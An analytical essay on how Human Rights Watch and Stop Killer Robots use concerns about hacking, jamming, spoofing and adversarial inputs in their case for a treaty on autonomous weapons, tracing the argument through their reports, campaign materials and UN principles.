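# Hacking and spoofing in the case for banning autonomous weapons: Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots

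## The campaign for a ban and its main objections to autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human approval once a person has activated it. Stop Killer Robots' policy brief *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) explains that sensor processing determines which object the weapon hits, and exactly when and where.

Two organisations have led the public case for banning autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, an international non-governmental organisation (NGO) that documents abuses and lobbies governments, has called for a ban since November 2012. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of NGOs that Human Rights Watch helped to found, has done so since its launch in April 2013 and is usually called "the Campaign". Their case is mostly moral and legal, but at the launch one of the Campaign's leading scientists also warned that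 an enemy could hack, jam or deceive these weapons. It is far less clear how much their case depends on that warning.

### The organisations

Before Human Rights Watch took up autonomous weapons, its Arms Division led the coalitions behind the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions. It also worked for the 1995 protocol that pre-emptively banned blinding lasers. The organization has since cited that protocol as the model for acting early on autonomous weapons.

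Human Rights Watch regularly writes with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School, where students learn human rights practice by working with organisations in the field. In a submission to the UN secretary-general, Human Rights Watch counted more than two dozen reports on autonomous weapons since 2012, most of them written jointly with the clinic. The two also share a principal author, Bonnie Docherty, so there is little point in looking for differences between their positions on this subject. According to a note in *The Need for and Elements of a New Treaty*, Docherty was both a senior researcher in Human Rights Watch's Arms Division and an associate director of the clinic.

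The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of NGOs. Representatives of seven NGOs agreed to form it in New York on 19 October 2012, and it went public in London on 23 April 2013 with *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013). By then nine NGOs sat on its steering committee. Some had taken up the issue before Human Rights Watch did. Article 36, a British group, had called for a ban in March 2012, and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists, ethicists and lawyers, had campaigned against armed autonomous robots for even longer. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the coalition until 2021. According to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*, it now has its own staff and more than 300 member organisations, and Human Rights Watch is one of twelve groups on the steering committee.

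Stop Killer Robots' *Become a member organisation* requires applicants to endorse the call to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons and to accept a membership agreement and code of conduct. Under the coalition's *Membership Procedures* (2021), the steering committee can expel a member that "fundamentally changes its position" on fully autonomous weapons. But members need not agree on every reason for a treaty, so a warning about hacking from a roboticist in one member group is not necessarily the view of Human Rights Watch or the coalition.

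### From a preemptive ban to a two-part treaty

The first demand, made by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic in *Losing Humanity* (2012), was that all states prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, both by treaty and in national law. The report sorted robotic weapons by the human's role in the decision to fire. A weapon with a human "in the loop" fires only on a human command. A weapon with a human "on the loop" picks targets and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. A weapon with the human "out of the loop" does so without human intervention. The report used "fully autonomous weapon" for out-of-the-loop weapons and for on-the-loop weapons with so little supervision that the override was of little use.

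Fully autonomous weapons did not exist in 2012, and some experts thought they were 20 to 30 years away. The proposed ban was preemptive because states rarely give up a weapon after they have paid for it. It did not cover existing defences such as the US Navy's Phalanx gun, first installed on a ship in 1980, which senses incoming missiles and fires at them. Human Rights Watch classed the Phalanx as automatic, a step short of full autonomy, and asked for further study of such systems.

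Two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, the US Department of Defense issued a directive that, for up to ten years, generally barred fully autonomous systems from using lethal force. Human Rights Watch (2013) called it in effect the world's first moratorium, but insisted on a treaty because the directive had an end date and senior officials could waive it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017) later made the same complaint about states that merely pledged not to acquire these weapons, because a policy can expire or a later government can replace it. In that statement, the coalition also told governments that it opposed only weapons that would attack without meaningful human control, not civilian or military autonomy in general. The Campaign uses "meaningful human control" to mean that a person understands and decides on the use of force closely enough to be responsible for it.

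As late as March 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) was still asking for one prohibition, on weapons without that control, plus a general principle of keeping it. The bigger change came that November with Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019), which Docherty prepared with her students at the clinic. The proposed treaty would apply to every weapon that selects and engages targets on the basis of sensor inputs, so that no troublesome technology slipped past the definition. Within that wide scope it had three parts:

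- a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force;
- prohibitions on systems that are unacceptable by their nature, above all those that work without such control;
- positive obligations, in other words regulations, to make sure that people keep control of all the rest.

The paper also broke control down into decision-making, technical and operational components. For decision-making, the operator should understand the surroundings and the system, and have time to think. The technical components are predictability, reliability, a flow of information to the operator and a way to intervene after activation. The operational components limit how long the weapon runs, over what area and against which kinds of target. The list does not include resistance to enemy interference. "Reliability" could cover it, since a weapon that obeys a forged signal is hardly reliable,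 but the paper defines that word as consistent performance and does not mention an adversary.

In 2019 the campaign said the treaty "could" include a second prohibition, on weapons that target people. By 2021, when Stop Killer Robots published *Stopping Killer Robots*, a guide for policymakers, this prohibition was a firm part of the demand. The coalition's policy page, *Our policies*, applies it even where a human keeps control. The page also gives examples of what the other prohibition would cover: a weapon whose area or duration of operation nobody can limit, or one whose type of target could change mid-mission without human approval. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) sets out the same two prohibitions and the same regulation of everything else. On these terms, the treaty would cover a ship's missile defence, which could presumably stay in service if its crew kept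 meaningful control.

The word "preemptive" has meanwhile become less accurate. Stop Killer Robots' timeline, *The story so far*, notes a UN report on munitions in Libya programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The group's briefing *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says autonomous weapons are now reaching the battlefield, for example in Ukraine, and counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. About a dozen countries oppose one, including the United States, Israel and Russia, according to the Campaign's tally in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). The November 2026 conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and talks will continue to 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

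When the proposal was to ban a single class of weapon, any serious defect in that class supported the ban. Under a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates others, an argument about hacking must also show that the risk is a reason to outlaw a system, and not only a reason to build and use it more carefully.

### The main objections

The moral objection is that a machine should not decide to kill a person. Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, said at the Campaign's launch that handing over such decisions "crosses a fundamental moral line". Later versions of the objection appeal to dignity. A weapon that recognises people by weight, heat or sound reduces them to data points and cannot understand the value of a life. Stop Killer Robots' *Problems with autonomous weapons* calls this digital dehumanisation. Human Rights Watch accepts that technology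 might one day overcome the difficulty of assessing a target, but holds that the weapons would still violate human dignity.

The legal objection concerns two rules of the laws of war. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. To show why a machine would fail at distinction, Human Rights Watch imagined a frightened mother running after her children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could understand the scene, but a machine might register two armed individuals and a third person charging. The group's example for proportionality was an enemy leader in a city street. A school bus could drive into view at any moment, and the target's value changes with the course of the war. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed an "ethical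 governor" that would check a strike against legal constraints, then weigh civilian damage by algorithm before letting the weapon fire. He argued that robots might obey the law better than soldiers because they do not feel fear or anger, though he granted that it was too early to know whether the scheme would work. Much of this dispute is about what machines will be able to do, so technical progress could affect it more than it affects the moral objection.

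Another objection is the accountability gap, the claim that no one could fairly be held responsible for an unlawful killing. Human Rights Watch argued that it would be difficult and arguably unfair to blame the commander, programmer or manufacturer for an act they neither ordered nor could foresee, and that punishing the robot would be meaningless. Without someone to punish, the law deters less and victims get no justice. The proposed treaty would address this by keeping a person in meaningful control, whom a court could then judge.

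Other objections concern the consequences for peace. Leaders who risk no soldiers of their own may go to war more readily and shift the danger onto civilians. Rivals may feel compelled to match each other's weapons. Stop Killer Robots warns that because these weapons need no rare or costly raw materials, manufacturers could mass-produce them and armed groups could acquire them. Human Rights Watch adds that the weapons' speed could drive a crisis out of control, and it classes all these objections as "security concerns". Enemy interference with the weapons would belong in the same category.

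### Hacking, jamming, spoofing and adversarial inputs

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, warned in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' launch statement that "computer controlled devices can be hacked, jammed, spoofed" or simply fooled by people. These are different ways to interfere with a weapon, such as a drone ordered to find and destroy tanks inside a marked area.

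*Hacking* means gaining unauthorised access to the drone's software or links. An intruder who got into the computer that loads the drone's missions could redraw the marked area to cover the owner's base.

*Jamming* means blocking a radio signal that the drone needs. A strong transmitter on the ground could drown out the control link, so an order to call off the attack never arrives.

*Spoofing* means sending a false signal that the drone processes as real. A fake GPS signal could shift the drone's calculated position by several kilometres, so that it searches for targets over a town when its computer locates it over the battlefield.

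A drone can use software called a machine-learning classifier to label objects in its camera images. An *adversarial input* is an object or image designed to make the classifier mislabel it. For example, a pattern painted on the roof of a bus might cause the drone to label the bus a tank. The painter would not need to touch the drone or send it a signal.

These techniques can produce two different dangers. In the first, an enemy takes control of the weapon and can turn it on its owner or on civilians. This requires access to the weapon's systems, and the obvious defences are ordinary computer security measures, such as encryption and checks on who is giving the order. The danger also applies to remotely piloted drones, which have a human in the loop, because anyone who seizes the controls can also fire the weapons.

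In the other case, the owner stays in command but the enemy feeds the weapon false information. The drone works as its makers intended, so securing its software would not help much against a trick such as paint on a roof. Soldiers fall for decoys too, but autonomy removes the person who might have looked at the image and hesitated. Deception is therefore closer than takeover to the Campaign's central complaint about human control. Hacking can lead to either danger, depending on whether the intruder seizes the controls or quietly alters the data. Jamming by itself leads to neither, though it can leave the owner unable to stop an attack.

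A passing mention of hacking in a campaign document may mean any of this, and it may carry a great deal of weight or none. Four questions help to tell:

1. Does the argument appear at all, and does it concern takeover, deception or both?
2. Where does it stand? A summary or a list of principal concerns holds what an organisation most wants governments to remember; a footnote or a quotation from an outside expert commits it to much less.
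3. What evidence do the authors cite: a recorded incident, a technical experiment, an expert's opinion, or nothing?
4. Does the treaty demand depend on it? If someone struck the passage out, would the authors still have their reasons for prohibiting the same weapons?

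## What Human Rights Watch's reports say about hacking and deception

Human Rights Watch said little about hacking in the reports that first made its case for a ban. In six publications from 2012 to 2016, the group mentioned cyberattack, jamming and spoofing only once, in a nine-page review of American policy, using a list taken from the Pentagon. None of the other five uses enemy interference with a weapon's software or signals as an argument, though most come close to the subject.

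### Trickery in *Losing Humanity*

*Losing Humanity*, the 50-page November 2012 report that opened the group's campaign, contains no argument from hacking, jamming or spoofing. In the accompanying press release, Human Rights Watch (2012) gave two main reasons for a ban. The weapons would lack the human qualities that act as checks on killing civilians, and the obstacles to holding anyone accountable would weaken the law's power to deter. Both reasons would apply even to a weapon that nobody had tampered with.

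Deception does come up in the report's discussion of distinction. Human Rights Watch quoted Armin Krishnan, who had written a book on the legality and ethics of autonomous weapons, as saying that insurgents could easily trick such robots. An insurgent might, for example, hide a rifle under a coat and walk like a shopper. This is one writer's opinion, with no test or incident behind it. It supports the report's objection that a machine cannot read people's intentions, but the objection doesn't depend on it, because Human Rights Watch argued the same point at much greater length without the quotation.

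The other passage appears only in footnote 67. It concerns the Harpy, an Israeli munition that flies over an area and attacks radar transmitters. Noel Sharkey, the roboticist who later spoke at the Campaign's launch, says that the Harpy cannot tell an air-defence radar from one placed on a school. An enemy could exploit that weakness by putting a real radar on a school, without forging any signal. But Sharkey's remark is about what the weapon can recognise.

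### The Pentagon's list of failures

Cyberattack first appears in Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, published in April 2013, the month the Campaign launched. The policy was the Pentagon's November 2012 directive, with its temporary bar on lethal force. The directive was partly meant to reduce failures that lead to "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that the operators did not intend to hit.

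The directive's glossary gives about a dozen possible causes of failure. Half are enemy actions: cyberattacks, infiltration of the industrial supply chain, jamming, spoofing, decoys and other countermeasures. (Infiltrating the supply chain means tampering with a part, such as a computer chip, before the manufacturer builds it into the weapon.) The rest are human error, poor interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, coding errors, weak communications and unforeseen situations on the battlefield.

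The Pentagon's directive covers both deception and takeover. It mentions decoys and spoofing, which are forms of deception, and elsewhere requires designers to minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", which is takeover.

Human Rights Watch repeated all this under the heading "Technical Concerns" and commented that the lists, while not a flaw in the directive, "serve as reminders of the dangers of fully autonomous weapons". It added no incident or experiment of its own. The lists have some value as evidence because the Pentagon had no obvious motive to exaggerate the weaknesses of weapons it might want to buy. But they contain only possibilities, with no estimate of how likely any of them is.

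The Pentagon also drew a different conclusion from the list. Its officials treated cyberattack and spoofing, like coding errors, as problems for designers and testers to reduce. Parts of the directive applied to existing, remotely piloted drones, which an enemy can jam or hack too. The list alone therefore does not explain why governments should ban fully autonomous weapons but keep remotely piloted drones.

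A footnote partly explains this. In it, Human Rights Watch reported Sharkey's comment in the *Guardian* in December 2012 that the failures on the Pentagon's list are largely outside the developers' control and therefore "show the weakness of the whole enterprise". If he is right, better design rules will not solve the problem, and a ban begins to seem the proper response.

Sharkey draws this conclusion too quickly, though. Developers cannot stop an enemy from trying to break into a control link, but they can encrypt it, and coding errors are within their control. Enemies also jam and decoy ordinary guided missiles, which no one proposes to ban for that reason. Human Rights Watch did not develop the comment. It attached the footnote to a sentence on a different subject, the unpredictability of robots fighting other robots, and left Sharkey's verdict on the "whole enterprise" out of the main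 text.

### Why tests may fail against an enemy who adapts

The review's argument about testing is more original. A waiver of the directive's bar on lethal force required two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve the weapon before its formal development and again before its use in the field. The weapon also had to pass tests under realistic conditions, including against "adaptive adversaries", meaning enemies who change their behaviour in response to what they face.

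Human Rights Watch doubted that anyone could carry out such tests properly. Its reasoning runs as follows:

1. A test tells the military how a weapon will behave in battle only if it resembles battle, and a realistic battlefield is difficult to recreate.
2. In a real war the enemy reacts. Fighters change their methods once they see what they are up against, and this is especially common in contemporary warfare.
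3. Testers will have trouble predicting those changes, so they cannot be sure of including them in the test.
4. It would therefore be "very difficult, if not impossible" to prove in advance that the weapon would protect civilians as the laws of war require in all circumstances.

The third step matters most, as an invented example shows. Suppose a drone's software mislabels one vehicle in 10,000 during testing. If it examines 100 vehicles on a mission and the errors occur at random, the chance of at least one mistake is about 1 per cent. Now suppose the enemy discovers that a certain pattern of paint causes the mistake. The enemy could make the software mislabel all 100 vehicles by painting the pattern on them. The test accurately measured how often the mistake happens by chance, but not how often it happens when an enemy causes it deliberately.

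The evidence for the argument is thin. Human Rights Watch attributed the doubts about testing to "some experts", whom it did not name, and cited no weapon that had passed its tests and then failed in the field. The reasoning is sound, but the standard in its last step is extremely high. No one can prove that a guided missile or a platoon of soldiers will comply with the law in all circumstances. A defender of the directive could reply that testers need only show that the weapon does better than the alternatives, and that they can have a team play the enemy and look for ways to trick it. Such a team would find some tricks, but a real enemy would have more time to search and more reason to succeed.

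To get from here to a ban, Human Rights Watch also needs the premise that a person in control would cope better than the machine with an unforeseen trick. That is plausible for paint on a roof but much less so for a forged satellite signal, which a human operator may have no way of noticing. The review does not compare how people and machines would cope. Its passage on testing does not mention hacking either. The concern there is that the enemy might change its behaviour, which could mean a technical attack or just taking off a uniform.

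In cases of "urgent military operational need", the deputy secretary of defense could also waive many of the testing and training requirements, leaving only the legal review compulsory. Human Rights Watch objected that the directive did not define the phrase and that officials could interpret it broadly. This objection was general, but it is especially relevant to enemy interference because a military is most likely to claim urgency during a war, when its enemy has strong reason to attack its systems.

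None of this was essential to the demand for a ban, which Human Rights Watch had made five months earlier without it. The review also gave other reasons why the directive was not enough. The directive had an expiry date, allowed waivers and exports, and did not bind the CIA, and rival states might develop the weapons first. The review's conclusion lists "the challenges of designing adequate testing and technology" among these reasons but does not mention cyberattack.

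### Switching off the restraints

The questions and answers that Human Rights Watch published in October 2013 no longer included the Pentagon's list of failures. None of the eleven questions concerns hacking, jamming or spoofing. The group justified its opposition mainly by citing the laws of war, the accountability gap and public conscience.

Human Rights Watch did address software in one sentence, when explaining why it wanted a ban and not regulation. It warned that repressive regimes or armed groups might acquire the weapons and "could turn off programming designed to regulate a robot's behavior". For example, a government might permit a drone that attacks only inside a marked area and only for an hour, but an armed group that captured or bought the drone could delete both limits.

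This differs from an enemy hacking into a weapon during a battle. The armed group already has the drone, so encrypting the radio link would not help. The drone would need software or hardware that resists tampering by whoever holds it. Deception is not involved either, because the new owner wants the weapon to work.

The warning outlasted the Pentagon's list. Human Rights Watch repeated it in *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014), a reply to twelve claims by critics of a ban, and in *Making the Case* (2016), which extended the reply to sixteen. By then the wording was that such groups might "alter or override" the programming. In all three documents, the warning is one of several arguments in the answer to people who prefer regulation. Human Rights Watch also argued that law-abiding states would be tempted to misuse the weapons in dire circumstances, that a ban would be easier to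 enforce, and that it would attach a stronger stigma to the weapons.

An obvious objection is that a group willing to delete a safety limit would also ignore a treaty. Human Rights Watch's answer is that a ban on development and production would leave fewer weapons for such groups to acquire. But this reasoning is hard to reconcile with the two-part treaty that Human Rights Watch later supported, because it would allow weapons with limits on their area or duration of operation, and a new owner could remove those limits.

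### An enemy who drops out of the argument

The argument about testing also survived in *Advancing the Debate*, but without any mention of an enemy. Human Rights Watch wrote that programming and testing in advance "can never replace human control in the course of operations", because no programmer or manufacturer could anticipate all the conditions that a weapon would meet. The argument would have been stronger if it had included an adversary who studies the weapon and deliberately creates conditions its makers did not anticipate.

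*Making the Case* does not mention spoofing in a passage where it would fit even more naturally. The passage answers one group of critics, who held that human control during design and deployment was enough because the weapons would behave predictably after that. Human Rights Watch replied that they would not, because parts of a large program may interact in ways that nobody has tested, and a weapon may use software that learns or that adapts old information to new surroundings. False data from an enemy is another source of unpredictability, and Human Rights Watch had already repeated a Pentagon list that included spoofing in 2013.

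The passage on military advantages is even more telling, because in it Human Rights Watch was looking for reasons the weapons would be bad for the armies that owned them. It argued that states in an arms race might field substandard weapons with untested features, and that the weapons could work without a communication link, leaving no one able to override them. If they operated in swarms, one weapon's malfunction could set off a massive attack and a response in kind. An enemy who took over part of a swarm could presumably cause the same disaster deliberately, but none of the sixteen replies mentions that possibility. *Making the Case* does refer to "security risks", but in the context of arms races and conflict between states, not computer security.

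The only deception Human Rights Watch still discussed was the ordinary kind, in which fighters hide who they are. In both replies to critics, it observed that combatants on contemporary battlefields often try to do this, and concluded that a weapon would have to interpret tone of voice, facial expressions and body language to tell who was a fighter. This is close to Krishnan's remark about tricking robots, but Human Rights Watch put more weight on the machine's lack of human understanding than on the fighter's cunning.

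The absence of hacking and deception from Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (May 2014) is less significant, because that report is about human rights law. It considers what would happen if police forces used the weapons, for instance against protesters, and bases its case on the right to life, the right to a remedy and human dignity. In one example, a machine misreads a person who appears threatening by accident because they don't know how to behave in front of a robot, but the person isn't trying to fool it.

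Human Rights Watch knew what Sharkey and Krishnan thought about trickery and technical failure, but it omitted those views and chose other parts of their work. It coordinated the coalition at whose launch Sharkey gave his warning, and it went on citing both writers. *Advancing the Debate* quotes Krishnan on people's natural reluctance to kill, and *Making the Case* uses Sharkey's work to distinguish automatic weapons from autonomous ones.

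### The space given to hacking, morality and accountability

| Publication | Year | Main grounds for a ban | Place of hacking and deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Losing Humanity* | 2012 | Laws of war, lack of human qualities, accountability | No hacking argument; a quotation on trickery and a footnote on the Harpy |
| Review of US policy | 2013 | Danger to civilians; a directive that is temporary and open to waiver | The Pentagon's list of failures; the argument about testing |
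| Questions and answers | 2013 | Laws of war, public conscience, accountability | No hacking argument; a warning that new owners could switch off restraints |
| *Shaking the Foundations* | 2014 | Right to life, right to a remedy, dignity | None |
| *Advancing the Debate* | 2014 | Laws of war, arms race, accountability, lack of compassion, morality | No hacking argument; the same warning about restraints |
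| *Making the Case* | 2016 | Laws of war, accountability, morality, arms race | No hacking argument in the sixteen replies; the same warning about restraints |

*Making the Case* allows the most direct comparison of how much space each subject gets, because Human Rights Watch replied to each one separately. The report analyzes accountability in ten paragraphs and morality in seven, and mentions in part of one sentence that somebody might alter a weapon's software.

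Accountability also had its own report, *Mind the Gap*, in April 2015, and dignity was one of the three subjects of *Shaking the Foundations*. The first footnote of *Making the Case* lists eight earlier Human Rights Watch publications on these weapons, none with a title about hacking or deception.

The 2013 review is the only one that gives more attention to technical dangers than to morality and accountability. It has a section on the technical dangers, but mentions morality only in passing and discusses accountability mainly in connection with the CIA. This is probably because the review critiques a Pentagon policy on preventing failures, so it had to discuss failures. Once the group could choose its own subject, it returned to law and ethics.

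Human Rights Watch had a good tactical reason not to rest its case on hacking. Critics said that a ban was premature because technology might solve the problems. In both replies to critics, Human Rights Watch answered that the accountability gap, the moral objections and the danger of an arms race had nothing to do with technological progress. It could not say the same of hacking, because a manufacturer can always promise stronger encryption or a classifier that is harder to fool, and the argument then becomes a dispute about engineering.

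Hacking also fits badly with the accountability argument, which depends on a killing that nobody intended. Human Rights Watch accepted that someone who deployed a robot to commit a crime could be held directly responsible. By the same logic, a hacker who seized a drone and fired on a market would be guilty of murder. Investigators might never find the hacker, but it would still be clear that the hacker was legally responsible.

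## What the Campaign and Human Rights Watch tell the public and governments

Stop Killer Robots makes its fullest argument about hacking in *Military and killer robots*, a web page for serving soldiers and veterans that has been online since at least November 2021. The page opens with the familiar objections about the laws of war, accountability and escalation. Further down, in the answers to frequently asked questions, the Campaign makes three claims about hacking.

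### The case put to soldiers

The Campaign first argues that autonomous weapons would depend on wireless communications, and that an enemy could "make systems inoperable or corrupt their programming" by hacking, jamming or spoofing those communications. Its evidence is one 2012 experiment in which researchers used a fake GPS signal to redirect an unmanned aircraft.

This claim is hard to reconcile with a passage two paragraphs earlier. There the Campaign lists the advantages that supporters see in autonomous weapons, including the ability to operate where communications are insecure. Unlike a remotely piloted drone, a drone that picks its own targets can carry on after an enemy jams its control link. The Campaign replies by comparing the supporters' case to old arguments for landmines and cluster munitions, and by pointing out that weapons can become more precise without losing human control,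 but it does not answer the point about communications. Its own standard makes the problem harder, because an operator who must be able to call off an attack needs a link to the weapon, which an enemy can jam.

The Campaign's second claim is that "more sophisticated hacking" could give an enemy complete control of an autonomous system, including the release of its weapons. It cites no case of anyone doing this, and changing an aircraft's course with a false signal gives an attacker far less control.

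The Campaign's third claim is that if an autonomous weapon hits friendly troops or kills too many civilians, it will be difficult to tell whether the weapon malfunctioned or an enemy tampered with it, which will widen the accountability gap. This partly resolves the poor fit between the hacking and accountability arguments, because a court can blame a hacker only if investigators establish that there was one.

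Suppose a drone destroys a crowded bus. The commander blames a forged signal, the manufacturer blames an intruder, and the enemy denies involvement. If nobody can work out why the software chose the bus, a court will struggle to convict any of them. An army that has made an ordinary mistake can also blame it on hacking or spoofing.

Autonomy causes only part of this problem. Investigators could have the same doubts about a remotely piloted drone, but they could ask the pilot what the screen showed and what order he or she gave. With an autonomous weapon, they would rely much more on the machine's records, which an intruder might have altered. Better records would therefore reduce the problem, and governments could require them without banning the weapons. The Campaign does not discuss this remedy or give an example of an investigation that failed in this way.

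The argument also doesn't really depend on an enemy tampering with the weapon. On its general page about the problems with autonomous weapons, Stop Killer Robots lists the inability to explain what happened as a separate objection. The Campaign argues that if people cannot find out why a weapon killed someone, the victim's family gets neither an explanation nor justice. Tampering adds another possible cause for investigators to consider, when the Campaign already thinks their investigation is likely to fail.

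That general page lists nine problems, from digital dehumanisation and algorithmic bias to society's relationship with technology. Hacking, jamming and spoofing are not on the list, so a member of the public who reads only this page will not learn that the Campaign makes an argument about hacking.

The Campaign's military page retells the story of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in September 1983 not to believe computer signals of an incoming American nuclear attack. The Campaign uses the story to defend human decision-making in general, but even on this page does not connect it with spoofing. Although no enemy had forged those signals, the story is an obvious illustration of what a person can contribute when a machine reports something false.

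### What campaigners learn to say

In the spring of 2019 the Campaign gave its volunteers a handbook, Erin Hunt's *Campaigner's Kit* (2019). Hunt, who worked for Mines Action Canada, a member group, collected chapters by several of the Campaign's leading figures. Mary Wareham, then the coordinator, wrote the introduction, and Bonnie Docherty co-wrote the chapter on legal arguments, but neither of them mentioned hacking.

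In a chapter on global security, Noel Sharkey offered campaigners ten concerns to use when arguing for a ban, starting with proliferation and a lower threshold for war and ending with "cyber vulnerability". He wrote that autonomous weapons are "inherently insecure" because of coding errors, malfunctions, poor communications "and especially enemy cyber-attacks", tampering in the supply chain, jamming and spoofing.

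The wording closely follows the Pentagon's 2012 list of possible causes of failure, which Human Rights Watch had repeated in 2013. For the kit's version, Sharkey dropped decoys, the list's plainest example of an enemy fooling a weapon without touching its electronics. He also added the word "inherently", which fits his 2012 comment that such failures are largely outside developers' control, but he gave no reason for it beyond the list.

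Sharkey described all ten concerns as among the strongest and did not say that he had ranked them, so putting cyber vulnerability last may not mean he thought it least important. Still, he gave it only two sentences, and the first, which the kit's designers printed in large type, is about the need for human control.

Another of Sharkey's chapters is more relevant to deception, although he did not apply it to that subject. It ranks five levels of human control, from a person who deliberates about a target before starting any attack (level 1) to a program that selects and attacks targets by itself (level 5). At level 3, the program selects a target and a person must approve it. Sharkey cited studies of people supervising Tomahawk missiles, in which operators at level 3 tended to accept the computer's recommendations even when those recommendations were wrong. Operators at level 1 were a little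 slower when things went smoothly, but coped well with wrong recommendations.

An enemy who feeds a weapon false data is trying to make it give a wrong recommendation. If these studies are a good guide, a person who merely approves the computer's choices would often approve that recommendation too. This supports the Campaign's case for *meaningful* control, because it suggests that only an operator with time and independent information would be likely to notice the error. It also means that having a human in the loop is not enough to protect against spoofing.

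Stop Killer Robots updated its handbook, the *Campaigner's Kit*, in February 2020. It now had a chapter on winning over military personnel, written by John MacBride, a retired lieutenant colonel, and Lode Dewaegheneire, a former Belgian air force officer. They listed "threat from hackers" among the arguments already well known within the Campaign, along with ethics, the law of war, accountability and friendly casualties. In the eighth of their ten key messages, they wrote that the Campaign believes an enemy can hack any autonomous weapon system and turn it "on friendly troops or civilians".

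This is the boldest version of the argument in the coalition's materials. It applies to every autonomous weapon and concerns takeover, and MacBride and Dewaegheneire presented it as the belief of the whole Campaign without offering evidence. A similar but milder sentence on the military web page describes any deployed system as "vulnerable to hacking, or malfunction".

It makes sense to raise hacking with soldiers, who would be close by if an enemy turned a weapon on its own side and may care more about losing control of their equipment than about digital dehumanisation. MacBride and Dewaegheneire also advised campaigners to be careful with the term "killer robots" among professional soldiers and to speak of "autonomous weapons systems". Yet the open letter that MacBride wrote for veterans and serving personnel to sign does not mention hacking, even though the argument is meant to help persuade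 them. Those who sign it object that machines would decide whom to kill, might fail to identify lawful targets and could not answer for their actions.

Spokespeople have also used the argument as one item among several. Peter Asaro, an affiliate scholar at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, spoke for the Campaign in an interview with The New Daily when the coalition had 59 member groups. According to Stanford CIS's *Why killer robots 'must be stopped'*, Asaro said that the weapons "could be subject to hacking, spoofing, and hijacking" and could start or escalate conflicts without human approval. Just before this, he explained how hard it would be to hold anyone accountable for war crimes, and afterwards he raised the moral objection to letting an algorithm kill. He mentioned both deception and takeover but did not elaborate on either.

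None of these pages, chapters or remarks mentions adversarial inputs, such as the painted bus roof. The Campaign came closest at its launch in 2013, when Sharkey warned that people could simply fool the weapons. Since then it has warned mainly about radio links and hijacked weapons. That is a strange choice for a coalition whose main demand is human control, because deceiving a weapon is more directly relevant to that demand than hijacking it.

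### What scholars found about the Campaign's rhetoric

Academic work on the Campaign's language also suggests that hacking is a minor theme. In *When stigmatization does not work* (2023), Solovyeva and Hynek, security scholars from Charles University in Prague, asked why ten years of campaigning had not produced a treaty. They split selected texts and images from the Campaign and its supporters into individual statements, then looked for shared themes and contradictions.

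They concluded that the movement had made the threat too broad. So many scientists, officials, journalists and activists had joined in that they no longer agreed on what a killer robot was, or on whether any existed. Supporters had also attached the issue to other fears and causes. Solovyeva and Hynek discuss *The Terminator*, public anxiety about AI, gender and racial bias, the earlier ban on blinding lasers, and weapons of mass destruction. Opponents could then dismiss the whole case as exaggerated. (The authors accept that campaigners had tried to discourage the comparison with *The Terminator*.)

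Hacking is not one of the themes they analyse. This is only weak evidence that the Campaign seldom used the argument, because they chose statements they considered representative and did not count how often each argument appeared. They do quote in passing a 2017 warning to the UN from the leaders of more than a hundred AI and robotics companies, including Elon Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, that autonomous weapons could be "weapons hacked to behave in undesirable ways". The leaders mentioned hacking in the same sentence as terrorists and despots, which gave it more prominence than the Campaign usually does.

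Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists, compared the Campaign with the earlier movements against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. Solovyeva and Hynek cite them for the view that the phrase "killer robots" conveyed "a simple and dramatic message". Rosert and Sauer argued in 2019 that the Campaign should put human dignity ahead of the objection that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants, which better technology might one day overcome. The same reasoning would also count against emphasizing hacking.

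### Safeguards, not a prohibition

Governments have addressed hacking more directly than the Campaign's general page does. In November 2019 the member states of the CCW, the UN treaty forum in Geneva, adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one of them, states developing or acquiring new weapons of this kind should consider physical security, the risk that terrorists might obtain the weapons, the risk of proliferation, and suitable safeguards, including "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing".

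The forum works by consensus, so opponents of a ban, such as the United States and Russia, accepted this principle too. Accepting it committed them to little, because a government complies by considering the danger and may then field the weapon anyway. The principle sets no minimum level of security. But its acceptance shows that governments there did not dispute that the risk exists. To make the risk a reason for prohibition, the Campaign would have had to show that safeguards cannot work well enough. The military chapter that it added to its handbook three months later asserts that any autonomous weapon can be hacked, but does not discuss safeguards.

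The treaty that the two organisations want would not prohibit weapons for being easy to hack. Human Rights Watch's 2025 report on human rights restated the two proposed prohibitions, which cover autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control and those that target people. A poorly secured weapon would fall outside both if it attacked only vehicles and a person kept meaningful control of it, while a weapon that targeted people would be illegal even if nobody could hack it.

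One could reply that nobody has meaningful control of a weapon that an enemy can take over. This is probably the best way to argue from hacking to a ban, but the Campaign did not make this argument in 2019, when it listed the elements of control without mentioning enemy interference.

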